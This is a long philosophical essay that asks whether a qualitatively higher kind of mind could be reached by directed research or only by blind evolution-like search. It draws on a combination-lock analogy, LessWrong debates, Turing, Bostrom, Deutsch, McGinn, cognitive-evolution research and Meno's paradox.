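# Can a New Kind of Intelligence Be Reached on Purpose, or Only by Blind Evolutionary Search?

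## The argument and the question it raises

Chimpanzees, the closest living relatives of humans, use tools, learn from one another and solve practical problems. But they do not write, prove theorems or build telescopes, and a larger troop with more time would get no closer to doing so. Human intelligence seems to differ from theirs in kind, and some people expect that there is another such step beyond the human level. A step is qualitative if the new kind of mind can do things that the earlier kind could not do with any feasible amount of time, memory or copies of itself.

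People disagree about how a new kind of intelligence could be reached. Engineers usually decide what they want and work towards it, but nobody planned the human mind. Evolution produced it without foresight, through inherited variation and natural selection. Some argue that the next kind of mind can arise only in the same way, because people cannot aim at a kind of mind they cannot describe. Others argue that knowledge and experiment let people search for new kinds of mind directly, and much faster than evolution did.

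### Searching for a code

People on both sides treat making a mind as a search, which means trying possible designs until one works. The mathematician Alan Turing went further in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. According to the extracts in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, Turing held that intellectual activity itself consists mainly of various kinds of search. He also described evolution there as a search for combinations of genes, judged by their survival value.

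A combination lock illustrates the other terms. A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 possible codes. If the lock is silent, a thief who tries a wrong code learns only that it is wrong. Whether the thief guesses at random or counts up from 0000, this is blind variation, the production of candidates without information about which of them are likely to succeed. Counting is just as blind as guessing, though it never repeats a code. The lock also provides a test, meaning a procedure that recognises a success without showing anyone how to build it. The thief can identify the right code only when the lock opens.

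Now suppose that the lock is worn, and each dial clicks when it reaches its right digit. The number of clicks can serve as an objective, the measure that a search is meant to increase. A thief who understands nothing about locks could keep turning random dials to random new digits, undoing any turn that loses a click. This adds selection, which means keeping some candidates and dropping others based on how well they do, and blind variation with selection is a simple form of evolution. A more observant thief notices which dial clicked, leaves it alone and works through the digits of the next one. This is directed search, in which knowledge, a model or a gradient guides the searcher towards promising candidates. A gradient is information about which small change would improve a design, and how steeply. The lock would have one if each dial also turned more loosely the closer it came to its right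 digit, because the thief could then feel which way to turn it after a notch or two.

For a thief who starts with four wrong digits, the average number of tries works out roughly as follows.

| What the thief can hear | How the thief searches | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the lock opens | Random codes, with no record of past tries | 10,000 |
| Nothing until the lock opens | All codes in order | 5,000 |
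| A click from each right digit | Random turns, undone if a click disappears | 75 |
| A click from each right digit | One dial at a time | 20 |

The figure of 75 is the sum of four average waits, one for each click. While *k* dials are wrong, a random turn has a *k*/4 chance of picking a wrong dial and a 1/9 chance of then setting it to the right digit, so the next click takes 36/*k* tries on average. The total is 9 + 12 + 18 + 36 = 75. With eight dials, the silent lock takes 100 million random guesses on average, while the clicking lock takes about 196 random turns, or 40 tries if the dials are solved one at a time.

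Biologists picture such differences as a fitness landscape, in which each possible design has a height that represents how well it does. The silent lock is a flat plain with a single spike, and the clicks turn it into a stepped hill. On the hill, searching blindly makes the thief four or five times slower. On the plain, even a clever thief has almost nothing to guide the search. Much of the dispute about higher minds is therefore about whether partial progress toward them improves performance, and whether people could detect the improvement. The lock is also simpler than the real problem in one respect, because anyone can list its codes in advance, but nobody has a list of possible minds.

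### The four premises

The argument for blind search runs as follows.

1. A qualitative step above human intelligence is possible.
2. Research can aim only at what it can describe, and minds below the step cannot describe it.
3. More computing power alone would not produce it.
4. Blind variation with selection needs no description of its result, and it has produced such steps before.

Therefore only evolution-like search can reach a qualitative step above human intelligence.

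As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. Premise 4 supports the claim that blind search *can* produce a qualitative step, but the conclusion is that *only* blind search can. A thief who opens the clicking lock by random turns shows that random turns can work, not that listening for the clicks would fail. A defender of the argument has to strengthen premise 4 to the claim that only blind variation with selection can produce a step of this kind.

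Asserting the stronger claim outright would assume the conclusion, so it needs support. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to provide that support by ruling out deliberate design and sheer scale. (Premise 1 matters less. Without it, the argument would still conclude that if such a step ever happens, blind search will have made it.) But ruling out two rivals establishes blind search only if there are no others, and directed search with a test is another. The observant thief never describes the code before finding it, yet does not search blindly. For the argument to be complete, Premise 2 must therefore cover every search that people steer, including those guided by clicks.

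History doesn't settle the question either. Evolution is the only process known to have made minds like ours, but for almost all of that time no other process on Earth could have competed with it. A commenter in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a thread on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, took natural selection as the only known member of the set of procedures that create intelligent systems, and asked how human minds compare with it. If human minds fall outside the set, people cannot build an artificial intelligence at all. If they belong to it but are no better than natural selection, people cannot build a superhuman one. If they are better, people can. The second conclusion is doubtful, since nobody has shown that natural selection stops at the human level. The comment also doesn't establish which case is true,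 and a defender of blind search would have to.

### The exchange about unknown unknowns

A dispute in the same thread covers nearly the whole argument. One participant granted that intelligence, unlike evolution, is goal-oriented, thinks ahead and can jump "fitness gaps". A fitness gap is a region of worse designs between two good ones, which evolution has trouble crossing because each step has to be useful in itself. But the participant saw no real difference between the two processes in finding "unknown unknowns", things people don't know that they don't know, because both depend on luck. The participant thought such discoveries matter most when the goal is a dramatic improvement in intelligence.

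The replier wrote that foresight and the power to jump gaps are very large differences between intelligent search and blind evolution, and that there are at least two more. An intelligent searcher can run experiments directly and can copy solutions that others have already found. On this account, writing has been such a successful technology because it strengthens several of these advantages at once.

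The first participant then fell back on a narrower claim, that evolution "makes better use of dumb luck by being blindfolded", because it finds things where a rational agent following the evidence would never look. The respondent answered that "never" is a very strong word, and that intelligence has had far less time than evolution. The respondent added that intelligence can even use evolution, through genetic algorithms, which are programs that vary and select candidate solutions. This last point is the most damaging in the exchange, because if an intelligent searcher can use blind variation wherever it helps, the advantage of blindness is available to intelligence too. The respondent did concede that if intelligence needed evolutionary timescales, nobody should expect it to improve itself explosively.

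The two were really arguing about explosive self-improvement. Alexander Kruel reused the first participant's wording in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post that others on the forum were linking to by November 2011. Kruel wanted to cast doubt on the idea that an artificial intelligence could quickly raise itself far above the human level, and had no plan for evolving one instead. The post compares intelligence to a searchlight. An explosion would require each increase in brightness to extend the beam by more than the distance to the next discovery grows, and Kruel saw no reason to assume that. The list of differences between intelligence and evolution now had five items, including experiment and copying, but Kruel still concluded that both "rely on dumb luck when it comes to genuine novelty".

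*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a follow-up from March 2012, comes closest to saying "only" when it states that the discovery of unknown unknowns "does not seem to be subject to other heuristics ...". It also puts a version of premise 3 as a question, asking whether a chimpanzee's brain sped up a million times would quickly reach the human level. Its best example of an unsignposted discovery is Benoît Mandelbrot's work on fractals, which film-makers later used to generate landscapes by computer, a use nobody could have foreseen. The example is good, but it does not show that the search was blind, because Mandelbrot chose the problem with a trained mathematician's knowledge, even though he had no film in mind. It supports research without a fixed practical goal, which is a much weaker claim than support for variation without information.

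Kruel's other evidence is the quality of evolution's designs. Evolution produced altruism, which Kruel thought human ingenuity had never matched, and aircraft still lack the manoeuvrability and energy efficiency of birds and insects. Commenters answered that selection among relatives explains much of altruism, that large machines are at a physical disadvantage against small animals, and that cars, trains and boats outrun anything that evolved. These points all compare the quality of products, but the argument for blind search is about which processes can produce them at all. Flight counts against Kruel's side on that question, because people built flying machines on purpose after hundreds of millions of years in which only evolution had produced flying things. *The Wonder of Evolution*, another essay on the forum, takes a more balanced view. It argues that evolution is marvellous because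 a natural process designs anything at all, and that this gives human designers no reason to imitate it.

One commenter under Kruel's post also objected to the other side's list of powers that separate intelligence from evolution, because animals have experimented and imitated one another for millions of years. The response was that a cat in a box with a trick latch does learn to get out, but its escape times fall slowly from trial to trial, whereas a sudden drop would suggest that it had understood the latch. Very few species learn to solve a problem by watching another animal solve it. So the distinction still holds, but as a matter of degree, because people experiment systematically and work out which change made the difference.

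A commenter there also raised an objection in a much later style, writing that evolution is a poor algorithm and that it is generally much faster to recast a problem so that it has a gradient and then follow it. Kruel had asked why no learning program had ever taught itself chess from the rules alone, and another commenter replied that one now had, by playing against itself. Kruel meant his question as evidence that machines do not find things out for themselves. It no longer supports that claim, though chess is a long way from a new kind of mind.

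### Turing's experimenter

Turing had compared the engineer with natural selection six decades earlier. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. Since nobody could expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt, the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing likened the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

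Turing hoped that this process would be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can judge sooner. More important, the experimenter doesn't have to wait for random mutations. Someone who can "trace a cause for some weakness" can probably think of the kind of change that would cure it. The observant thief does this by noticing which dial has failed to click. This advantage doesn't require foresight about the finished product, because a person can find out what is wrong with a machine without being able to describe a perfect one.

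This passage may not count strongly against premise 2. Turing offered it as a hope, after admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments. His experimenter also has an easier task than the one at issue, because the aim is to imitate an adult human mind and the experimenter has one to compare with. It is unclear whether people could recognise a weakness in a mind of a higher kind. However, Turing also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". If he was right, people can make a mind on purpose without a description of how it works, and premise 2 has to mean that they cannot even describe what it should be able to do.

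Turing did not dismiss chance, either. The same pages recommend a random element in learning machines, with a puzzle as illustration: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or draw numbers at random. Counting may run into a huge block without solutions, and drawing at random wastes little if there are many solutions, which Turing thought likely for a machine that learns to satisfy its teacher. (The puzzle itself has a single solution, 81. Counting finds it at the 31st try, while random draws take about 149 on average.)

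That leaves three possible answers to how a further qualitative step could come about. The first is design, in which people work out what the new kind of mind must do, or at least what is wrong with the present kind, and build accordingly. This requires premise 2 to be false. The second is blind search, in which people supply at most the computers and the conditions for selection. The argument allows only this answer. The third is a mixture, in which people choose the tests, trace the failures and follow gradients where they find them, but rely on blind variation where they have no sign of partial progress. Turing's child machine is already a mixture of this kind, because it combines an experimenter's judgment with a random element.

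## What would count as a qualitative step

Premise 1 of the argument for blind search is that a qualitative step above human intelligence is possible. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a difference in kind rather than degree. A gap is a difference in kind only if extra time, memory or copies could not feasibly close it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he distinguished three forms that a mind far above the human level could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it need not be faster or better at what humans already do. The first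 two add only time or copies, so only a quality superintelligence would be a qualitative step.

Quality is the hardest of these to define. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows Bostrom in defining a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is circular. Defining quality as whatever more time, memory and copies cannot replace avoids this problem, but a few hard cases show that this definition needs some care too.

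### Four hard cases

A human who thought a million times faster would get through a million years of thought in a year. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called such a mind weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be more than speed, and Vinge illustrated it by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. If it would not, dogs and people differ in kind, and not only in speed. By the same reasoning, the fast human is not a new kind of mind, because ordinary people could do the same work if they had longer. The exception is work with a deadline, such as a chess move with one second left on the clock. The definition of a qualitative step has to leave deadlines out, because otherwise every faster computer would count as a new kind of mind as soon as it could meet a deadline that slower ones could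 not.

Few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone who has learned long multiplication can do it on paper. Paper is extra memory, so a person with a notebook is not a new kind of mind. The paper would be little use without the method of long multiplication, but people invented that method and can teach it to one another. A mind's abilities must therefore include what it could learn or work out for itself. Otherwise, every child who learned algebra would become a new kind of mind.

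A large organisation can do far more than any of its members, but it doesn't qualify because it consists of copies in the relevant sense. It can also be slow. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, the reading group's notes point out, an employee can react at once, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures that put the employee there. The notes suggest that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable collective can do. People disagree about how much extra copies add. A commenter in the same discussion used four lists of significant advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries.

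When most people speak of a difference in kind, they have in mind a chimpanzee with unlimited time. The test has to hold the animal's biology fixed, since a population of chimpanzees with unlimited time might evolve into something else. It also can't rest on individual skills, because chimpanzees beat people in some tests of working memory. Chimpanzees lack a way to build on their discoveries, so with longer lives they might learn more tricks but probably wouldn't develop a science.

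*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, supports this with a wider comparison. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than leopards, but they don't dominate leopards and are sometimes eaten by them. If power over other species rose smoothly with intelligence, chimpanzees should have some of the advantage over leopards that humans have over both. The post infers a qualitative divide between humans and all other animals, and leaves open whether there is a similar divide above humans. The inference is not conclusive, because a gradual increase in ability can produce a sudden increase in power. One commenter pointed out that intelligence becomes much more useful once an animal can make better weapons than other animals grow.

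Bostrom's chapter suggests a further restriction, which is that the comparison should include what a mind can do with its tools but not what other minds it builds can do. The three forms of superintelligence differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. If building a successor counted as doing what the successor does, no mind built on purpose could be of a higher kind than its builder, and the argument for blind search would be true by definition. The border between tools and minds is blurred, since a good deal of software falls somewhere between the two.

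### How much is feasible

The definition depends on the word "feasible", which the theory of computation helps to make precise. A suitable gap is the one between polynomial and exponential growth. A polynomial method takes a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³, while an exponential method takes a number that, in the case of 2ⁿ, doubles whenever *n* grows by one. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson places this gap in a "middle ground" between small differences, such as *n* steps against 2*n*, and the difference between finite and infinite.

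At size 200, the *n*³ method takes 8 million steps and the 2ⁿ method about 10⁶⁰. More resources hardly help the 2ⁿ method. If one computer can handle at most size 60 with it, a million computers, each a million times faster, could handle at most size 100. A mind that had only the 2ⁿ method, and could neither discover nor learn the *n*³ method, would differ in kind from a mind that had both, even though it could solve all the same problems given unlimited time.

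### Steps that evolution has taken

Biologists have made several lists of past steps. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of major transitions in the history of life, most of which changed how organisms store and pass on information. When separate genes joined into chromosomes, they began to replicate together and could evolve into networks. When the free-living ancestor of the mitochondrion became part of a larger cell, most of its genes moved to that cell's nucleus and it could no longer reproduce independently. When many-celled organisms evolved from single-celled ones, their cells had to work together instead of each reproducing on its own. The last transition is language, which lets people pass on an unlimited range of information outside their genes.

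Others have proposed similar lists for minds. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of creatures by how they find good behaviour. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection, Skinnerian creatures also learn by conditioning, Popperian creatures try out actions in an inner model, and Gregorian creatures add language and social learning. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's list runs from the first learning with nerve cells, through simple and then unlimited associative learning, to imagination and then symbols.

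Barron and colleagues object that such lists favour changes that people find striking, above all those that made humans unusual. Lists of abilities also create a dilemma. If a new ability was useful at once, ordinary natural selection explains it and there is no need to speak of a transition. If it helped only distant descendants, its origin is unexplained, because natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits. They therefore look for changes in the brain's computational architecture, meaning the basic operations, memory and information routes from which it can build mental processes, and they identify five such changes.

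| New architecture | Examples | What changes | What can then evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydras, jellyfish | A net of nerve cells links senses and muscles locally | Habituation, simple association |
| Centralised | Flatworms, nematodes | A brain combines the senses and sends out commands | Generalising, learning across several senses |
| Recurrent | Insects | Results feed back into earlier stages | Working memory, selective attention |
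| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Several feedback systems work on the same information in parallel | Prediction over different timescales, flexible refinement through practice |
| Reflective | Humans | The brain represents and alters its own flow of control | Learning how to approach a task, efficient use of symbolic language |

Barron and colleagues take the term "reflection" from computer science, where it means a program's ability to read and change its own code. A person can learn a better method for solving a problem as well as its answer, and can pass that method on to others as instructions. Groups can then carry out computations that no member could manage alone.

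Each change, they suggest, may have begun as a way to save energy. A network with feedback can use the same cells several times where a one-way network would need extra layers, which use more energy. A lineage may have gained no new mental abilities at the transition and evolved them only later. Brains do not fossilise, so this is only an account of how the transitions could have happened. If it is right, a new kind of mind can exist well before it does anything new, and comparing scores from before and after the change would show nothing remarkable. Any search that selects minds by their performance, whether by people or by nature, could therefore miss it.

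Barron and colleagues also call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive". Each depends on the ones before it, but the result is not better in general. A nematode survives damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a honeybee can find its way around after a few short flights. The word "above" in premise 1 is therefore misleading. A defender of the premise needs an architecture that would allow abilities humans lack, even if it meant losing others.

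Specialists do not agree on the list either. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, from December 2025, describes transitions in how nervous systems are organised. Its early transitions correspond closely to the nerve net and the central brain, but the two accounts diverge after that. Specialists can study living animals and still disagree about past steps, so we should not expect a clear verdict on a future one.

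### The jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch argues that there is no further step, because humans have already crossed the last threshold in what he calls a jump to universality. Written numbers illustrate the idea. Roman numerals need new symbols for larger numbers, and each new symbol extends their range by a limited amount. Decimal notation can write every whole number with ten digits. A later notation may be shorter or quicker to use, but it can't write any whole number that decimal notation can't.

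Computers made a similar jump. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can check whether the brackets in a formula match, but only up to a certain depth, because it runs out of states to keep count with. An unlimited tape to write on removes that limit. In 1936 Turing described a machine with such a tape that can imitate any other machine of the same sort, given a description of it, and nobody has built a device that can compute anything more. In his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson used this ceiling to argue against the idea that future minds will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He reasoned that any machine that reaches it can simulate any other, so people could play the history that faster minds made "in extreme slow motion" and still understand it.

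In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applied the same reasoning to thought. He argued that all thinking is computation, so human brains can think anything that an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Patel, he explained that a brain's hardware can run any program that fits in its memory, and its software can form any explanation.

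In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch defended the claim about explanations against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. If people lack something else, he argued, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, reproduces the passage.

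On this view, a concept that no human could grasp would have to be too large for human working memory, which notebooks and computers already extend. A superintelligence would resemble a brilliant person with faster thought, better recall and a longer attention span. It could be very powerful, but the gap between it and people would not be like the gap between people and ants. Deutsch is more cautious than some of his followers. In the book, he grants that there might be further levels between an artificial intelligence and a universal explainer, and only "tentatively" assumes that there are none.

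Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, comes to a similar conclusion from history. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves over generations, and chimpanzees have neither. A species can acquire these for the first time only once, and later advances, such as more accurate physics and a larger energy supply, improve on what it already has. Vinding also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can apply their sciences of mind to minds more capable than their own.

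This argument rules out less than it seems to. Nobody can repeat the first acquisition of language, but that does not exclude gaining some other entirely new ability. Describing a mind in general terms is also different from doing what it does. Someone who knows a computer's speed and the rules of chess can set limits on a chess program without finding any of its moves. Vinding uses chess to suggest that the best humans are already fairly near the top. The highest human rating is 2882, estimates put perfect play at around 3600, and a beginner starts at about 300. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent would score less than 2 percent against them, and chess is a closed game with a built-in ceiling.

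### What universality leaves out

Turing's universal machine has unlimited tape and time, which no brain or computer has. One of Deutsch's defenders in the LessWrong discussion replied that people can always make more memory when they need it. That is fair for modest needs but not for exponential ones. Deutsch told Patel that some travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. So universality limits what any mind could do with unlimited resources, whereas a qualitative step concerns what is feasible. Such a step is still possible within that limit, but it requires tasks that are feasible for the higher mind and infeasible for people. There may be few of these, because problems that take exponential time for every possible mind don't qualify.

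Very simple systems can also be universal. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, can carry out any computation if the grid is large enough, and nobody thinks it intelligent. An ant's brain with enough external memory may be universal in the same limited sense. Deutsch comes close to accepting this for apes, and guessed in the interview that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. But if ants, apes and people all have universal hardware, that hardware does not explain the differences between them and cannot rule out another difference of the same size. A natural reply is that the universality that matters is in human software, since people invented universal machines and nobody can teach an ant to operate one. That may be right, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim about explanations, which no theorem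 like Turing's supports.

A person can run a program without understanding what it does. If a higher mind had a thought that took 10¹⁵ elementary operations, a person doing one operation per second with pencil and paper would need about 32 million years to reproduce it, and might still not know what the thought was about. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that the understanding would belong to the combination of person and pencil, and compared the case to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone answers messages in Chinese by following written rules without knowing the language. Another commenter rightly objected that Deutsch does not equate computing with explaining. But if the two are different, the ability to simulate a higher mind is no evidence that people could understand it.

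Differences in ability among people are a difficulty for Deutsch. If universality is all or nothing, either every healthy human has it or a boundary lies somewhere between the ablest people and the least able. Patel cited a survey of adult literacy in which more than a fifth of Americans were at the lowest level and could not, for example, total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have come up with quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, such people are limited by their software, meaning their culture, interests and existing ideas, and that they could acquire what they lack. Patel countered that identical twins who grow up apart have very similar test scores, and Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured trait might lead parents to treat them alike. It is hard to see what result would count against this position, because any failure to understand something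 can be attributed to a lack of interest or preparation.

The line between kind and degree may also be visible only in retrospect. Anatomically modern humans appeared roughly 200,000 years ago, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. An observer comparing the first humans with other apes would have seen somewhat better communication and copying, and might reasonably have called both differences of degree, because what set those humans apart was mostly what their descendants could build on these abilities. People looking for a step above themselves are in a worse position, since they would also have to recognise an ability they do not have.

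### Closure, realms and hierarchies

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn named the opposite view cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. A monkey's mind is closed to the electron, and McGinn argued that human minds may be closed in the same way to whatever in the brain gives rise to consciousness. This answers Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism, because closure is a relation between a fact and a particular kind of mind. Quantum physics was no more supernatural when no animal on Earth could understand it. It is still unclear whether humans are closed to anything. Unlike monkeys, which cannot even ask about electrons, people can state the problem of consciousness and argue about it, and their failure to solve it so far proves little. A clear example of human closure is hard to find, because anyone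 who could spell out the missing theory would already understand it.

McGinn describes minds with limits on what they can come to understand. Several kinds of mind might instead have no such limits but think in radically different ways. Some writers on artificial intelligence call such a way of thinking a cognitive realm. Evolution is a speculative example, because genomes come to fit their surroundings without containing anything much like a belief.

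If we treat minds as learning algorithms, they can differ in what they learn, what feedback they learn from and what counts as success, or in which hypotheses they can frame and which they favour at the outset. Differences in goals and feedback may not last, because agents able to rewrite themselves might all settle on the same form. Differences in hypotheses could be more fundamental. Suppose only some of a lamp's 100 switches matter, and the lamp lights up whenever an odd number of those are on. A learner that judges each switch separately will find that none of them makes any difference on average. A learner that guesses which switches matter has about 10³⁰ sets to try. But a learner that treats every observation as an equation about odd and even numbers can work out which switches matter from little more than 100 random observations.

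People can learn to use such equations, so the lamp example does not show that there are two kinds of mind. A separate realm would need hypotheses that people could not translate into their own without an exponential loss. No one knows whether all efficient ways of framing hypotheses can be translated efficiently into one of them. If they can, and human thought amounts to that one, Deutsch's conclusion would hold even with feasible resources.

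Computer science also describes infinitely many kinds of intelligence. Wiedermann (2010), in *On Super-Turing Computing Power and Hierarchies of Artificial General Intelligence Systems*, modelled intelligent systems as machines that interact with their surroundings and change in ways no algorithm determines. In this model, systems form a hierarchy in which each can solve strictly more problems than the ones before it, and some can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

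The extra power comes from information that no program could generate. Theorists call it advice, a string of symbols that the machine receives for each size of problem. For example, no single program can determine, for every *n*, which programs of length *n* eventually stop. But if the advice is the number of such programs that stop, the machine can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. The number is only about *n* binary digits long, but nobody knows of a physical process that would supply it for every *n*. Mathematicians have worked out comparable facts for a few very small machines. In 2024, for instance, they proved that a two-symbol Turing machine with five states, started on a blank tape, either stops within 47,176,870 steps or runs forever. Each such result takes a new proof, and no general method can produce them all. The hierarchy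 therefore shows that higher kinds are conceivable in mathematics, but gives no reason to think that evolution, engineers or anyone else could reach them.

### What premise 1 can claim

If Deutsch is right about explanations, premise 1 is false. There would be no higher kind of mind for either blind search or research to find, so the dispute over the two methods would be about speed, memory and knowledge. If McGinn is right about human limits, premise 1 becomes plausible and premise 2 gains support, because no research plan could set out a theory beyond human concepts. But being unable to grasp a theory of some mind would not by itself prevent people from noticing what that mind can do.

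Under the idea of cognitive realms, premise 1 depends on the unsolved problem about translation. Wiedermann's hierarchy supports the premise only if we can say where the advice would come from. Barron and colleagues provide the best precedent for it, because they describe several changes in architecture that opened up new abilities, but their work doesn't show that another such step is possible beyond reflection.

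Defenders of the argument for blind search have the strongest case if they claim only that some tasks are feasible for a possible mind but not for humans. Turing's limit on what can be computed does not refute this claim, but nobody has proved it, and the human case shows that such a difference can go unrecognised for a very long time.

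## Can research aim at something it cannot describe

Premise 2 of the argument for blind search is that research can aim only at what it can describe, and that minds below a qualitative step cannot describe what lies above it. The first claim is much older than the dispute about minds. In Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from around 385 BC, one speaker argues that nobody can look for what they do not know.

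### Meno's paradox

Socrates and Meno, a young aristocrat, have both tried and failed to say what virtue is. When Socrates proposes to keep looking, Meno asks three questions. How will Socrates look for something when he knows nothing about its nature? Which of the things he doesn't know will he look for? And if he finds it, how will he know that it is the thing he didn't know? In the translation that Haslanger gives to MIT philosophy students in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, Meno asks how Socrates will "aim to search" for it, which is close to the wording of premise 2.

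Socrates calls the argument "captious" (in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation) and restates it as a dilemma in which people can't inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to inquire into. He leaves out Meno's last question, about how to recognise the answer, though that question matters most for a search guided by a test. Fordham University's teaching page *Meno's Paradox* illustrates the problem with the chiliagon. Someone who doesn't know the word can't tell whether a chiliagon is a polygon with 1,000 angles or 1,001.

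Plato has Socrates answer that the soul is immortal and learned everything before birth, so what people call learning is recollection. To demonstrate this, Socrates questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, then asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but the drawing shows that this would give sixteen square feet. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then gets stuck. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy sees that a square built on it has an area of eight square feet.

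The demonstration answers Meno even if learning is never recollection. The boy could not have named the length he was looking for, because it is 2√2 feet, about 2.83, and no whole number or fraction equals it exactly. Socrates tells him to point to the line if he would rather not give a number. But the boy knew from the start that the square drawn on the line had to have an area of eight square feet, so he could check every guess against that. Fine (2014) argues in *The Possibility of Inquiry* that Plato's solution rests mainly on the difference between knowledge and true belief. A person can look for something without knowing what it is, as long as they have some true beliefs about it, as the boy did about areas.

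On this reading, Meno's paradox applies only to things about which the seeker has no true beliefs. People have at least one true belief about a higher kind of mind, which is that it could do things they cannot, so the paradox does not apply to it. However, the boy had a teacher who knew the answer and drew the diagonal for him. He could check the answer once he saw it, but he might never have found it alone.

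### Predicting a discovery

The philosopher Karl Popper raised a different difficulty in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* summarizes his argument. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. There can then be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and historical prophecy fails.

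The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper thought it convincing in itself that, if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post explains that anyone who had a clear idea of the internet in 1957, including how it would work, would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) adds the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and limited resources of his day. Malthus could not allow for discoveries about farming that nobody had made yet.

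Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but he said he had developed one elsewhere, and he published it in *The Open Universe* in 1982. Its conclusion is that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, to predict a result, a predictor would have to do the work that leads to it, and by then it would have the result. Popper held that the argument excludes only predictions that depend on knowledge nobody has yet, so economists can still predict what will happen under specified conditions.

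In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point with an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Asked what a wheel is, the predictor describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then stops, because describing the wheel has already invented it. MacIntyre held that the same goes for every radically new concept. He added "radically" because writers such as Jules Verne described flying machines before anyone built them. For people who already know about birds and machines, a flying machine only combines two familiar ideas.

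MacIntyre's second argument, which comes from mathematics, is weaker. He imagined a program that could identify some unproved formulas that someone will prove within ten years. He thought a theorem by the logician Alonzo Church made this impossible, because it rules out any general procedure for deciding which formulas have proofs. But the program would have to be right only about some formulas, and Church's theorem allows that. The obvious way for it to be right is to find the proofs itself, but then it would be making the discoveries instead of predicting them. This agrees with the example of the wheel but doesn't strengthen it. MacIntyre conceded that he had no strict proof, and said only that he could make no sense of the idea of predicting radical innovations.

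Both philosophers make a good case that nobody can state the content of a radically new discovery before making it. If a design for a mind depends on ideas no one has had, nobody can write it down yet. This does not rule out looking for such a design, or even expecting one to turn up. Ballor, in *Tempering predictions of progress*, quotes MacIntyre with approval but points out that radical innovations are statistically quite likely, although we can't know what they will be.

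Researchers can aim at a discovery they cannot describe in advance, and much of ordinary science depends on this. Stone Age villagers could not have predicted the wheel, but they could have tried anything that might let five people move a heavy stone instead of twenty. A cart would have met that goal, but so would rollers or a tamed ox. In 1900, no physicist could have described quantum mechanics, but physicists knew that their theory failed to match the measured spectrum of light from hot objects. Their search for a formula that matched it led them to quantum mechanics.

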